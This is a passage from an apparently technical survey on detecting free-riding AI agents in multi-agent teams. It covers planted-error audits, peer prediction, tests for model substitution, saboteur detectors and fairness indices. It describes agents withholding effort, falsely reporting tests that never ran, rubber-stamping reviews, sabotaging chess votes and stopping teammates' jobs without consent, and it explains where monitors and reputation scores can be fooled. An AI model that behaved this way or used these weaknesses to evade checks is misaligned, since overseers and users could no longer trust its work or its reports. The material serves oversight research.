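An auditor might estimate the first term by ordering the agent to do every check, or by running the promised model in its place with the full token allowance. Suppose the team solves 60% of tasks without the agent, 70% with it, and 85% when it makes a full effort. The agent contributes 10 percentage points but holds back another 15. That shortfall is evidence of free-riding if the agent or its operator also saves something by doing less.

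### Crediting a checker that finds nothing

A checker's contribution can be measured only over many runs, as with the second code reviewer described earlier. In a run where the work was already sound, a careful check scores zero, the same as no check.

Suppose 10% of a writer's drafts contain a serious error, the checker catches 80% of these, and the writer then corrects them. The success rate rises from 90% to 98%, so the checker's leave-one-out contribution is 8 points, even though it doesn't change the outcome in 92 of every 100 runs. Its Shapley value is 4 points, because in half of the orders it joins before the writer and has nothing to check. This value is lower because the checker depends on the writer, so it isn't evidence of low effort.

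Shapley values count supporting work such as checking if the checker is in the groups that the auditor tests. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents propose ways to solve a task and score one another's proposals. Part of the largest agent's value came from scoring proposals, even when the system chose smaller, cheaper agents to do the work.

Since every honest check in the example has the same expected value, the fairest approach is to credit each one with 0.08 of a success, whether or not it finds anything. The auditor then needs evidence that the checks happen. It can get this by planting realistic errors in a random sample of drafts and removing them before delivery. An agent that approves everything unread would catch none of these errors, while one that catches 40 out of 50 has a catch rate of 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

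The auditor should also count how often the checker rejects sound work, because otherwise an agent could earn full credit by rejecting every draft without reading it. If the checker rejects 5% of the sound drafts and nobody recovers them, the team loses 4.5 points, which reduces the checker's contribution from 8 points to 3.5.

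## Detecting free-riders from their outputs

Contribution scores measure how much difference an agent made, but not whether it did the work it could have done. To judge that, an overseer (a person or program that watches the team) can usually see final answers, messages, timing and token counts. Each form of free-riding leaves its own trace in these records, but any of these traces can also have an innocent cause.

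| Form | Likely trace | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld effort | Fewer tokens, tool calls or seconds than on similar tasks | An easier task or a more efficient method |
| Withheld information | A finding in the agent's log that never appears in its messages | The agent overlooked a teammate's need for it |
| Low-quality work, including model substitution | More failures on tasks with known answers, or wording typical of another model | A hard run of tasks, or a change in the provider's settings |
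| Misleading output | A message about work that is missing from the tool log | A lost log entry or an honest mistake |

The clearest evidence is a mismatch between an agent's messages and the log of its tool calls. If an agent reports that a program passed its tests and the log contains no test run, the report is false, whatever the reason. Checking this is very easy, as long as the log comes from the software that runs the tools and the agent can't edit it.

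Token counts and response times are weaker evidence. Busy servers slow down honest agents too, and when an outside provider runs the agent, that provider reports the token counts. High token use doesn't prove useful effort. In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), Xie, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that prolonged discussions raised its team's token use but hardly changed the team's accuracy.

The other checks compare an agent's output with a known answer, another agent's answer, the agent's own earlier work, the typical output of the promised model, or labelled examples of bad behaviour. They are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most.

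### The reviewer who approves everything

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which many auditors vote on whether each step of a model's reasoning is sound. The auditors can be people, language models or ordinary programs, and they earn money for correct votes. An auditor can free-ride by approving every step without reading it. The researchers estimate that 70% to 85% of steps are sound, depending on the task, so such an auditor is usually right.

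The next table compares three imaginary reviewers when 80% of the items are sound.

| Reviewer | Sound items it approves | Errors it catches | Correct votes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Careful but mediocre | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Careful and skilled | 95% | 80% | 92% |

The first two reviewers have the same accuracy, so an overseer who ranked reviewers by accuracy could not tell them apart, even though one catches most of the errors and the other catches none.

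TRUST's own scoring has this weakness. After every vote, an auditor's reputation moves towards 1 if the vote was correct and towards 0 if it was wrong, so it eventually settles near the auditor's accuracy. In the paper's worked example, honest human auditors get 30% of their votes wrong, so their reputation settles at about 0.70. An auditor who approved everything without reading it would settle at about 0.80. Auditors earn 6 for each correct vote and are fined 8 for at most half of their wrong ones, so an honest auditor earns an average of at least 3 per step, and one who approves everything earns at least 4. Huang and colleagues expect the reputation of auditors who read nothing to decay eventually, but under this formula it would not. They also calculate that malicious auditors lose money, but they assume these auditors always vote wrongly.

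A few such reviewers can let many more errors through. Suppose five reviewers vote on each item, at least three must object for it to be rejected, and each careful reviewer independently catches 80% of errors. About 6% of errors get past five careful reviewers. If one of the five approves everything, 18% get through, and if two do, 49% get through.

Huang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a remedy: planting known errors at three levels of difficulty. Obvious errors include arithmetic contradictions, subtle ones include a reversed sign or confused units, and specialist ones include a drug that the patient must not take. An honest auditor's approval rate should vary with the difficulty of the material, whereas an auditor who reads nothing approves nearly everything at every level.

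A few planted errors are enough to expose such a reviewer. An honest reviewer that catches 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of missing five in a row. If the errors are subtle and an honest reviewer would catch only 30% of them, it takes thirteen misses in a row to reach the same 1%. Obvious errors are the most informative, because a weak but honest reviewer should catch them, while it would miss many of the subtle ones. If a reviewer misses even the obvious errors, the overseer can order it to check one of those passages again. If it then finds the error, it was able to do the work and had not done it.

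The same method works for other roles. An overseer can give a research agent a question with a known answer, or ask an agent for an item it certainly holds. If one task in fifty is planted, the team does about 2% more work, and an agent that handles 500 tasks receives about ten planted ones.

### Comparing answers when nobody knows the right one

When a task has no known answer, an overseer can give it to a second agent and compare the results. Checking a tenth of an agent's work this way adds about a tenth to the cost of that work. If the two answers differ, the overseer needs a third opinion to find out which is wrong.

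The agents must answer separately so that they can't copy each other. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large groups of agents recommend unfamiliar songs, with or without a running count of the others' recommendations. The counts set off cascades in which the favourites depended less and less on the songs' appeal. The agents generally followed the crowd far more than people do, and were less able to correct themselves. TRUST guards against copied votes by having every auditor submit a coded version of its vote before any auditor reveals its own.

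Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score separate answers against one another with a method called peer prediction. One model, the expert, estimates how likely a participant's answer is, then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant earns

score = log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before).

If an agent's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the agent earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 10%, the agent loses the same amount. A blank or vague answer barely changes the probability and earns about zero, so the method is promising for catching agents that put in little effort. The participants take turns in both roles, and the method averages their scores.

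Qiu and colleagues prove that honest, informative answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof assumes that all participants and experts have the same expectations about how answers are related. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version for large, varied groups, but a team of four or five agents is not large. If most of the team runs on one model and makes the same mistake, the mistaken answers predict each other well, and the one agent that got it right may score lowest. The printed algorithm also pairs each answer with itself, which could reward an answer just for being hard to guess, so implementations should leave those pairs out.

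Peer prediction did well in tests on models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. A model that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. These tests concerned deception and differences in ability, so it is uncertain how well the method detects a capable agent that is saving effort.

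Agents can also grade one another's answers. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of answers that includes its own. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found that scores depend on whether models grade themselves, whether they can see who wrote an answer, the order of the answers, and how strict each judge is. An overseer should therefore hide names, shuffle the answers, ignore self-ratings, and have the same judges grade everyone.

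Huang and colleagues tried to measure how far models favour their own work. GPT-OSS-20B approved its own reasoning more often than DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's, by 44.4 points. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B also approved GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning more often than its own, by 11.3 points. The researchers describe the first result as favouritism and the second as excessive self-criticism. But GPT-OSS-20B is a much larger model, so some of the preference both models showed for its reasoning may have been deserved.

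### Scoring an agent against its own record

An overseer can also look for changes in an agent's behaviour over time. Suppose an agent has used an average of 4,000 tokens per task, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The average over 25 new tasks would have a standard deviation of only 200, so a fall in that average to 3,400 is unlikely to be chance. It may still have an innocent cause, such as easier tasks, which is the likely explanation if teammates' token use on the same tasks fell just as much.

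A record of approvals is useful for detecting free-riding by reviewers. If a reviewer used to reject 15% of drafts and now rejects 2%, the writers may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Planting a few errors in the drafts and checking whether the reviewer catches them can show which explanation is right.

Xie and colleagues built a more elaborate version of this check. A model scored each agent's messages on six personality traits, compared later scores with the first ones, and asked the agents further questions. Across four kinds of covert misbehaviour and three team structures, the method caught 56% to 78% of the bad agents. Between 16% and 25% of the agents it flagged were honest. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Those error rates are too high to justify acting on the method alone, but it could help an overseer decide where to plant tasks.

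Comparing an agent's outputs with its own past record detects only changes, so it misses an agent that has done too little from the start. A model update can also suddenly change an honest agent's style, and the overseer then needs a new baseline. Credibility scores, like those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, are also a record of past behavior, but they track the team's results more closely than the agent's effort.

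### Testing which model is running

In a team with outside providers, the overseer may need to check that a provider is running the model it promised. Providers substitute other models often enough to make this worth testing, at least among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) sent identifying questions to 24 model services run by such resellers. Eleven failed, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Some requests for GPT-5 brought answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

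*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why substitution is hard to prove from outputs alone. A provider may use a different model for only some requests, so most answers still come from the promised model. Two audits from 2026 address this case and need only the text the service returns.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the service for random numbers, coin flips and short strings of digits. (This is a third group with a Zhang as first author.) Language models are poor at being random, and each has its own habits. The researchers train a program on answers from a trusted source of the promised model and from likely substitutes, then count the answers that look unusual for the promised model. The share of requests that went to a substitute is

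The share of the service's answers that come from the substitute can be estimated as (unusual answers from the service − unusual answers from the real model) ÷ (unusual answers from the substitute − unusual answers from the real model).

For example, suppose 2% of the real model's answers look unusual, 62% of the substitute's do, and 20% of the service's do. The estimated share of requests sent to the substitute is then (20 − 2) ÷ (62 − 2), or about 30%. In tests on commercial models, the audit detected substitution at this rate 85% of the time and wrongly flagged honest services 1.7% of the time. The 85% detection rate applies only to pairs of models whose typical answers differ enough. The auditor can also use a small trial run to determine in advance how many requests the audit will need.

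A positive result doesn't prove that the provider used a different model. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared services that offered the same model, the audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these results to real technical differences, such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Whether such a difference breaks the provider's promise depends on the contract.

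*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests a service with ordinary questions. The auditor runs the promised model on a separate computer and calculates how surprising each of the service's responses would be if that model had written it. Honest providers also change the text, for instance by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Such changes affect all the responses, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the responses whose surprise still exceeds the expected level by more than three standard deviations. The service fails if the count is higher than the promised model would be likely to produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

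The requests for a 200-request audit cost less than $0.16, and the audit also took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The next table shows how often it detected substitution when the promised model was Qwen3.8-27B and the service used its default settings.

| Substitute | 5% of requests switched | 10% switched | 25% switched |
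|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The audit works well when the substitute is clearly a different model. It almost completely missed the previous version of the promised model when the responses came from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests did not help at the 10% rate. Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that a provider has not swapped in a closely related model. The researchers created these mixtures from real responses and did not catch any provider substituting models.

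*API-TAIL* needs a copy of the promised model, so it can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT. The random-number audit can check them if the auditor has a trusted source to compare with. Both studies tested plain model services. An agent with its own hidden instructions and tools would be harder to check.

### Prompted and trained detectors

The most resource-intensive approach is to build a detector that reads the team's messages. *GAMBIT* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested several such detectors on a team of four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that discussed and voted on chess moves. In some games, one agent was secretly a saboteur and argued for weak moves. Detecting a free-rider is a similar problem, because the detector also has to judge an agent's good faith from plausible messages.

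The detectors all judged the same 240 messages from bad agents and 720 from honest ones. Some detectors were Gemini with a prompt, with or without labelled examples. The others were two versions of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on about 22,000 labelled cases. One version was trained with ANIL, which prepares the model to adapt quickly to new kinds of bad agent, and the other with standard training, which does not.

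| Detector | Bad agents caught | Honest agents flagged | Cost of the 960 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples | 86.7% | 11.1% | $5.51 |
| Gemini, 5 examples | 99.6% | 7.8% | $12.90 |
| Gemini, 10 examples | 99.6% | 6.4% | $27.55 |
| SmolLM3, standard training | 86.7% | 0.14% | No API charge |
| SmolLM3, trained with ANIL | 86.7% | 0% | No API charge |

When given examples, the prompted model caught nearly every bad agent but also flagged many honest ones. The trained detectors missed about one bad agent in eight and almost never flagged an honest one.

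This comparison favors the trained detectors, because 178 of the 240 bad agents followed strategies from the detectors' training data. On the 62 unfamiliar strategies, the ANIL detector initially caught only about 48% of the bad agents' messages. It can be adjusted to a new case with ten bad and ten honest messages that someone has labeled. One such adjustment raised its F1 score, which combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of accusations that are correct, from 0.55 to 0.74 on average. With standard training, the score rose only from 0.54 to 0.56.

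The prompted model's results also vary with the set-up. In a separate test on complete discussions, again without examples, Gemini missed 61% of the bad agents. An overseer should measure a detector's error rates on the team's own work before relying on published figures.

### How false alarms add up

Even a fairly low false alarm rate can lead to false accusations in most games, because an overseer makes many judgements. A chess game with three honest agents and twenty turns requires 60. If the errors are independent, a detector with a 6% false alarm rate wrongly flags an honest agent at least once in about 98% of games (1 − 0.94⁶⁰). At a false alarm rate of 0.14%, this happens in about 8% of games.

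When free-riders are rare, a detector can also make more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are free-riders. A detector that catches 99.6% of free-riders and flags 6.4% of honest agents would flag all 20 free-riders and about 63 honest agents, so about three in four accusations would be wrong. A detector that catches 86.7% of free-riders and flags 0.14% of honest agents would flag about 17 free-riders and one honest agent.

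Le Mercier and colleagues found that rarity also affects how a detector should adapt. Adapting the ANIL detector improved its F1 score in tests where one message in six came from a bad agent. When only one in 76 did, the same adaptation raised the share of bad messages it caught from 48% to 69%, but the share of flagged messages that were actually bad fell from 82% to 36%. Learning from equal numbers of bad and honest examples had made the detector flag too many messages. They advise using ordinary messages from honest agents to reset the detector's threshold after adaptation, so that it suits the share of bad agents the overseer expects in practice.

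Waiting for several flags also helps. Suppose the overseer acts only when an agent has five flags in twenty turns. At a false alarm rate of 6.4%, an honest agent reaches five flags less than 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three honest agents does is about 2%. A bad agent whom the detector flags 99.6% of the time would nearly always reach five flags by the fifth or sixth turn. These figures again assume independent errors. If an honest agent's writing style triggers a detector, the detector will keep flagging that agent, so repeated flags from one detector are weaker evidence than agreement between different kinds of check.

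### Whether teammates should judge

Teammates see an agent's work first and often know most about it. Heo and colleagues studied how well teammates use this knowledge in 720 three-minute episodes of their four-player cooking game. The episodes covered three kitchens, two sets of instructions, and either an honest team or one of three types of bad teammate, with 30 episodes for each combination. Among the bad teammates, the Reneger breaks its promises, the Misallocator takes over other players' jobs, and the Disruptor leaves ingredients in out-of-the-way places.

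| Bad teammate | Episodes in which a message named it | Episodes in which one message named it and described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% |

The teams were good at noticing that something was wrong, although they took about thirty actions longer with the Disruptor than with the others. The high rates of naming the bad player may be inflated, because asking it to fix something counted as naming it, and an honest player in the same job would also have received requests.

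Correcting the problem was harder. Output recovered clearly only in teams with a Reneger, where the speaker often did the neglected job itself instead of arguing about it. With the Disruptor, teammates repeated the same request without new information in 64 of 90 episodes. Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when a single message both names the culprit and describes the problem. Alternatively, problems that are easy to describe may also be easy to work around.

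The teams also overreacted. Instructions to identify and confront the culprit raised output by 2.1 soups in teams with the Disruptor, but lowered it by 3.0 soups, or 37.5%, in honest teams. They raised output with the Misallocator from 5.0 soups to 6.5, and made no real difference with the Reneger. Even if every bad teammate were a Disruptor, the instructions would raise average output only if more than about 59% of teams contained one.

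Le Mercier and colleagues compared teammates with an outside monitor more directly. The table gives the median score of the position after twenty moves, in hundredths of a pawn. A positive score means the team is ahead. The bad agents were the most effective ones in the study.

| Who watches | Honest team | One bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +198 | −284.5 |
| Teammates, after a warning that one of them may be an imposter | +46.5 | +145 |
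| A monitor that reports to the teammates | +93 | +30.5 |
| A monitor that removes agents it flags | Not tested | +262 |

The warning helped when a team had a bad agent, but it led agents in honest teams to accuse one another, and sometimes themselves, and to use 57% more tokens on reasoning. By these medians, a warning does more good than harm only if more than about a quarter of teams contain a bad agent.

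Reports from the monitor confused the teammates. Some took a 0% probability of being an imposter to mean that an agent played good chess, and others took it as a sign of guilt. The monitor did best when it acted by itself. It flagged the bad agent in only about a third of its turns, but a single flag was enough for removal, so it removed the bad agent in 89% of games, after an average of seven moves. Over all twenty games, the monitor removed one honest agent.

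Each result comes from twenty games with one model, and individual games varied widely, so the exact scores are uncertain. Chess also suits an outside monitor because a chess engine can rate every move and the monitor can read the whole discussion. In ordinary work, a teammate may be the only one who knows that a promised file never arrived.

It is better for teammates to report what they observe and for an outside monitor to judge whether an agent is free-riding. An agent can report a missing file to the monitor without accusing anyone in front of the team, and the monitor can check the log. Self-interested teammates are also poor judges because they may gain a larger share of the reward if a colleague is excluded. An overseer should test the monitor too, using planted cases that include honest agents with unusual styles, and measure how often it flags honest agents and how often it misses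 free-riders.

### Evidence before exclusion

Removing an agent also removes whatever it contributes. Xie and colleagues compared removing an agent that kept arguing for inferior solutions with reminding it of its role and task over several messages. Removal raised accuracy by around 10 points in several of the knowledge and arithmetic tests, but lowered it on programming problems under all three team structures. The researchers suggest that the programming teams needed the extra member. Reminders raised accuracy on the programming problems by 2 to 4 points.

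In most teams, a single flag should therefore lead to a closer look. The overseer can have the agent's recent work rechecked, give the agent planted tasks, and move critical jobs elsewhere in the meantime. These steps are easy to reverse if the agent turns out to be honest.

Before excluding an agent for free-riding, an overseer should have four pieces of evidence:

- *The work is missing or poor.* Planted tasks or a mismatch with the tool log show this more reliably than a detector's opinion of the agent's messages.
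- *The agent could have done better.* It succeeds on similar tasks when ordered to do them, and the cause is not a missing tool, a redundant role or conformity with its teammates.
- *The agent or its operator gains something.* The evidence might be lower token use, a cheaper model or a reward for other work.
- *A second kind of check agrees.* If a detector and a set of planted tasks each wrongly accuse 5% of honest agents, for unrelated reasons, both accuse the same honest agent only 0.25% of the time.

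A team can act on less evidence when mistakes do little harm. In the chess team, a monitor could remove an agent after one flag because it made only one false accusation in 3,184 judgements of honest teams, and because three good players still played well. The same rule would be reckless if the detector flagged 6% of honest agents, or if the suspect were the team's only programmer.

If a suspected free-rider is doing damage, the overseer can suspend it while collecting the rest of the evidence. But if an agent free-rides and still contributes something, excluding it without a replacement makes the team's results worse, so the overseer should first try to get it to do the missing work or find another agent that will do the whole job.

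## Judging whether work and reward are shared fairly

Suppose four agents contribute 10, 10, 10 and 2 units to a team's result and split the reward equally, so each receives 8. Whether this is fair depends on what should be equal, and no formula can determine that. There are at least four candidates, and they lead to different conclusions about the same team.

| What should be equal | Verdict on this team |
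|---|---|
| Reward | Fair, since each agent receives 8 |
| Work | Unfair, since the fourth agent did a fifth of what each teammate did |
| Reward per unit of contribution | Unfair, since the fourth agent earns 4 per unit and the others earn 0.8 |
| Burden relative to ability | Fair if 2 was the most the fourth agent could do and 10 was the most the others could do |

The last standard is closest to the definition of free-riding. An agent that can do only 2 units of work because it runs on a small model meets that standard, even though it earns five times as much per unit as its teammates.

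### Who can be treated unfairly

If separate companies run the agents and share a customer's fee, each company pays for its own computing, so one that does 10 units of work for the same pay as a partner that does 2 can reasonably complain. When each agent represents a different person, those users also have a claim to fair treatment, because a badly negotiated meeting time disrupts someone's day. Someone who owns an agent or supplies data to it may also expect a return in proportion to what the agent or data contributed.

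None of these claims requires the agent to have interests. If one company runs all four agents for one user, uneven work wrongs nobody, though it may be worth investigating as a sign of waste.

An auditor should therefore add up the contributions and rewards for each party with a claim. If one company runs the third and fourth agents, it contributes 12 of the 32 units and collects half of the reward. An equal split between agents lets a company earn more by entering more agents, so an equal split between companies may be fairer.

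### Three measures of evenness

Raj Jain and two colleagues proposed Jain's index in 1984 for shared computer systems. The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of income inequality. Normalised contribution entropy measures how evenly a team's total contribution is spread over its members. For *n* agents, the formulas are:

Jain's index = (sum of the amounts)² ÷ (*n* × sum of the squared amounts)

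Gini coefficient = sum of the gaps between all pairs, counting each pair twice ÷ (2 × *n* × sum of the amounts)

Normalised entropy = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p*) ÷ log₂ *n*, where *p* is an agent's fraction of the total

If all agents have equal shares, Jain's index is 1, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the entropy is 1. If one of *n* agents has everything, Jain's index is 1/*n*, the Gini coefficient is (*n* − 1)/*n* and the entropy is 0.

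For the work in the example, Jain's index is 32² ÷ (4 × 304), or 0.84. The fourth agent differs from each of the other three by 8, so the Gini coefficient is 48 ÷ (2 × 4 × 32), or 0.19.

| Quantity | Amounts | Jain's index | Gini coefficient | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Reward per contribution | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 4 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.77 |

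If all four agents contribute 2 and receive 2, every fairness index gives a perfect score, whether the auditor applies it to work, reward or reward per contribution. If each agent could have contributed 10, their burdens relative to ability are also equal. Yet the team produces 8 units instead of 32. The same thing happens in the public goods game when everyone keeps their units. An auditor therefore needs to compare the team's total with what it could have produced, as well as calculate a fairness index.

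The measures also become less sensitive to a single idle agent as the team grows. If one agent of four does nothing and the others work equally, the entropy is 0.79. With one idle agent of eight, it is 0.94, which is higher than the 0.91 in the example, where every agent did some work.

The ratio of reward to contribution is the measure closest to the usual complaint about free-riders. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks*, apply Jain's index and the Gini coefficient to this ratio in a system where participants supply data and earn an allowance of AI computing. They set the ratio to zero for anyone who contributes nothing, since it would otherwise be undefined. This is harmless in their scheme because such a participant also receives nothing.

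In a team that splits rewards equally, the same convention hides the worst free-riders. If the fourth agent in the example contributes nothing, each agent receives 7.5. The three workers receive 0.75 per unit of contribution, while the convention gives the idle agent a rate of zero, so it looks like the least rewarded member of the team. Jain's index rises from 0.57 to 0.75, although the free-riding has become worse. It is better to list agents that receive a reward for no contribution separately.

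Jain's index also depends on which way the ratio is taken. Suppose three agents contribute 2 each, a fourth contributes 10, and each receives 4. The index for reward per unit of contribution is 0.84, which makes this team look fairer than one in which a single agent free-rides on three others. Measuring contribution per unit of reward reverses the ranking. An index is useful for tracking a team over many runs, but an auditor has to look at each agent's figures to see who is losing out.

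### Measuring work and burden

Work is easiest to compare when software records what each agent produced. In *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), teams of four to eight agents explored a map, collected wood, sand and stone, and delivered them to warehouses. Each agent could see only its surroundings. The researchers computed the normalised entropy of the agents' deliveries. They included agents that delivered nothing but excluded runs in which no agent delivered anything.

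Entropy was higher and varied less when the agents' messages followed a protocol with set fields for an agent's state, observations and plans. The protocol also raised the teams' scores by about 1 to 4 points out of 100. Since it changed only how the agents communicated, some of the earlier unevenness probably came from poor coordination rather than unwillingness to work.

Deliveries are only part of what an agent contributes. In one run, an agent told a teammate about a warehouse that the teammate couldn't see. The teammate took four units of sand there, and the team's score rose from 8 to 12. A count of deliveries credits all four units to the carrier and none to the agent that found the warehouse. An auditor who used this count to look for free-riders would penalise scouts. A fairness measure therefore needs an accurate estimate of each agent's contribution.

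Excess burden is a more careful measure for cases where the fair amount of work differs between agents. In an experiment by Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, five assistants each managed a private calendar with 16 slots. Together they had to schedule five meetings, one after another, with three participants in each. Making room for a meeting could mean moving an errand or an earlier meeting, at a cost to that person. A solver that could see all the calendars found the cheapest possible schedule. Then

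excess burden = an assistant's actual cost − its cost in the cheapest schedule.

The fairness score is the average distance between an assistant's excess burden and the mean for its game, so lower is fairer. Suppose one assistant bears a burden of 5 where the least burdensome schedule gave it 2, and the other four match the schedule exactly. The excess burdens are 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6. The first assistant is 2.4 from the mean and the others are each 0.6 from it, so the average distance is 0.96.

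This allows for some people having fuller calendars than others, but it also treats the schedule with the lowest total burden as fair, however lopsided it is. If that schedule makes one person move three errands and nobody else move any, a team that follows it has no excess burden and gets a perfect score.

When every move cost 1, the seven models scored between 0.40 and 0.62. When moves cost between 1 and 3, the scores ranged from 0.63 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini. A simple program that sent all the costs to the organiser, who then picked the lowest-cost slot, scored 0.67 and scheduled every meeting. Llama's 0.63 was slightly fairer, but it scheduled only 77% of its meetings. A meeting that never takes place imposes no cost on anyone, so failures can make a model look fairer than it is.

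GPT-5.4 Mini suggested times about as often as the other models, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the others. On average, its schedules cost 1.49 more than the cheapest one, over twice the excess of any other model. Withholding this information therefore seems to have hurt the person it represented, which is the opposite of free-riding. It may have been following its prompt, which told assistants not to share their cost figures and to describe difficulty only in general terms.

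### Measuring who benefits

Yadav and colleagues reported a Gini coefficient for the number of tasks each agent completed in their information-sharing teams. Agents earned money only for the tasks they submitted, so the task count measures the benefit each agent received. An agent that sent its teammates everything they needed but finished few tasks itself would have a low count despite its help.

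The Gini coefficient was 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.21 for o3 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1-mini. All ten agents in a team ran on the same model, so the inequality within a team does not come from differences in ability between models. Chance explains much of it. The GPT-4.1-mini teams finished only about 12 tasks per run, and if 12 tasks were distributed among ten agents at random, the expected coefficient would be 0.44, the same as the observed figure.

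Chance also affects comparisons before and after a change. The small bonus for sharing that nearly tripled o3's output also lowered its Gini coefficient from 0.21 to 0.08. Part of that drop came from having more tasks to distribute. Random allocation would give a coefficient of about 0.27 for the 34 tasks o3 finished without the bonus and about 0.16 for the 100 it finished with it, so its earnings were more even than chance in both cases. An auditor can account for this by pooling many runs or by comparing each figure with its chance level.

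When each agent serves a different user, the users' results matter more than the agents' earnings. *Worse Together* applies Jain's index to the results of four users whose agents shared one computing budget. Claude Opus 5 spread the results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The paper compares each team's index with that of the most valuable plan rather than with 1, which would mean equal results. This is sensible because the users' jobs differed in importance, and the best plan may leave less urgent jobs unfinished.

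Here too, even results across users did not mean that the team did well. Across all team sizes, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% when a single Opus 5 agent served all the users. The index also excludes runs in which all four users got nothing, because it is undefined for them.

### What a network adds

In many teams, not every agent can talk to every other. An agent with more connections receives more requests, so it has more chances to contribute and often to earn rewards.

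Suppose a team has one agent in the middle and three on the outside that can talk only to the middle one. Each connection gives both of its agents 4 units of useful work to do. If everyone does all of their work, the middle agent contributes 12 units and the others contribute 4 each, which gives a Jain's index of 0.75. If the middle agent then starts to free-ride by ignoring two thirds of its requests, all four agents contribute 4 units and the index rises to 1.00, which makes the team look perfectly fair.

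Dividing by the number of connections solves the problem in this example, but real connections carry different amounts of work. Comparing agents in similar positions is safer, such as one outer agent with another, or the middle agent with other models placed in the middle. A team that can move its agents can also give each one a turn in every position. Zou and colleagues did something similar by balancing the starting calendars across models and rotating the participants in each meeting.

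An agent's position can affect its rewards even more than its work does. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studies AITRAP, a public platform where 22 agents post pieces of reasoning that build on one another. Agents earn credits for posting and gain more when others extend their posts. On 25 October 2026, the Gini coefficient of their scores was about 0.58 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.72). The Gini coefficient of their post counts was 0.75 in a snapshot three days earlier. The table shows four of the agents.

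| Agent | Posts | Score | Score per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| traeglm | 33,952 | 20,141 | 0.59 |
| agentglm | 2,928 | 18,907 | 6.5 |
| qwenwork | 8 | 7,782 | 973 |
| mulerun_sa_v3 | 3,533 | 178 | 0.05 |

The differences in score per post are very large, but they do not show who was free-riding. The eight posts by qwenwork may have been excellent, or they may have been in places where other agents were bound to build on them. One post on the platform had about 5,960 extensions and a nearly equal score. A fairer test would compare posts that appeared at about the same time, on the same problem and at the same point in a chain of reasoning.

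The wide interval describes how much inequality might vary among similar groups of agents. There is little doubt about how unequal these particular scores were, because Lei and Lei had data on all 22 agents. Who owns the agents is a larger uncertainty. When Lei and Lei treated some of the agents as belonging to one party, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.63 and the share of the top four rose from 49% to 57%. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, also created the platform, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence.

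Totals can hide unfair treatment within pairs. Suppose agent A receives ten requests from B and ten from C, and answers all of C's and none of B's. Its overall response rate is 50%, the same as if it had answered half of each teammate's requests, but B's user gets nothing from it. A table of requests and answers for every pair would show this. The table needs data from many runs, because each pair may exchange only a few messages in a single run.

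One agent can also harm another without lowering the team's total. In *Worse Together*, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank teammates' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The team may have gained, but a user whose job was stopped still has reason to complain, and only a record of which agents acted against which teammates would reveal the harm.

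### Even shares or the ablest agent

Splitting work equally can be expensive when agents differ in ability. If a task costs $1 with a strong agent and $3 with a weak one, splitting 40 tasks equally costs $80, while giving them all to the strong agent costs $40.

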